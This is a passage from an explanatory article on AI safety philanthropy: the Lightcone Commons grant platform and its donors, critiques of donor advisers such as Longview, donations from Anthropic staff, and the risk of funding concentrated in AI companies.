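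The first donors also already knew the field. Habryka's provisional list totaled about $24 million. Tallinn offered $10 million of that if others matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them. Mowshowitz strongly backed the platform, though he would also earn fees from it. One of his readers wondered why donors should rely on Lightcone to coordinate funding when it often seemed close to running out of money itself.

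By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided its first round of grants. Its *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* shows that it had also begun taking applications for a separate fund on how people reason and form beliefs. The grant process therefore works, but it will take longer to learn whether the evaluators chose well. Someone will have to go back and check, as Sempere did for the Long-Term Future Fund.

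In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) worried that the field was returning to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022 and asked what Lightcone Commons could do about it. He wanted somewhere to report bad conduct. Chen answered that AI safety should have a court to settle allegations such as those against Nonlinear, so that each event or programme would not have to investigate them again. The New York diamond dealers had such a court, but they also had a club that could expel people. The platform's own penalty applies to donors, who can never take part again if they commit money and don't pay within two months.

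### Donations from Anthropic's staff

Habryka most wanted to reach donors who worked at AI companies, especially Anthropic. Anthropic has reportedly agreed to give $3 for every $1 of shares that some early employees donate, so a gift of $1 million becomes $4 million. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, Chen had heard guesses that donations would be about $100 million that year and $10 billion the next. Habryka found the $10 billion plausible, though neither man had firm figures.

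Chen had the impression that most Anthropic employees who could already sell shares planned to give mainly through Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Habryka didn't blame the employees, since they had few alternatives, but he blamed people in EA who, fearing the money would otherwise never reach charity, praised Longview's advisers as completely trustworthy. He called this partly "a con". He thought they should have said that the advisers were probably better than most, but that donors should still be very suspicious of anyone in that position. MacAskill had also left out the doubts when he vouched for Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk.

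Habryka, a competitor, predicted that many of these employees would feel burned within a year or two, once they learned that advisers had kept unusual projects from them or had avoided grants that might annoy another funder. Longview publishes an annual report on its public fund, which took in $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025. But that fund is tiny compared with the sums Anthropic's staff may give, and readers can learn little from its report about the private advice that rich donors receive.

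Donors have another reason to want some distance from applicants. Mowshowitz expects the wiser ones to fear losing the ability to have normal friendships and conversations once people know they are giving money away. A platform where donors can read applications without meeting anyone would help. *We're building grantmaking.ai* proposes something simpler, a public database of safety projects with signals about whom to trust, and a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000 to test it.

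None of these methods changes where the money comes from. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported that Claude had put it at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn, Moskovitz and the companies' own staff had much of their wealth invested in AI. A safety organization with grants from all of them might appear to have several independent donors and still lose most of its income in the same month.
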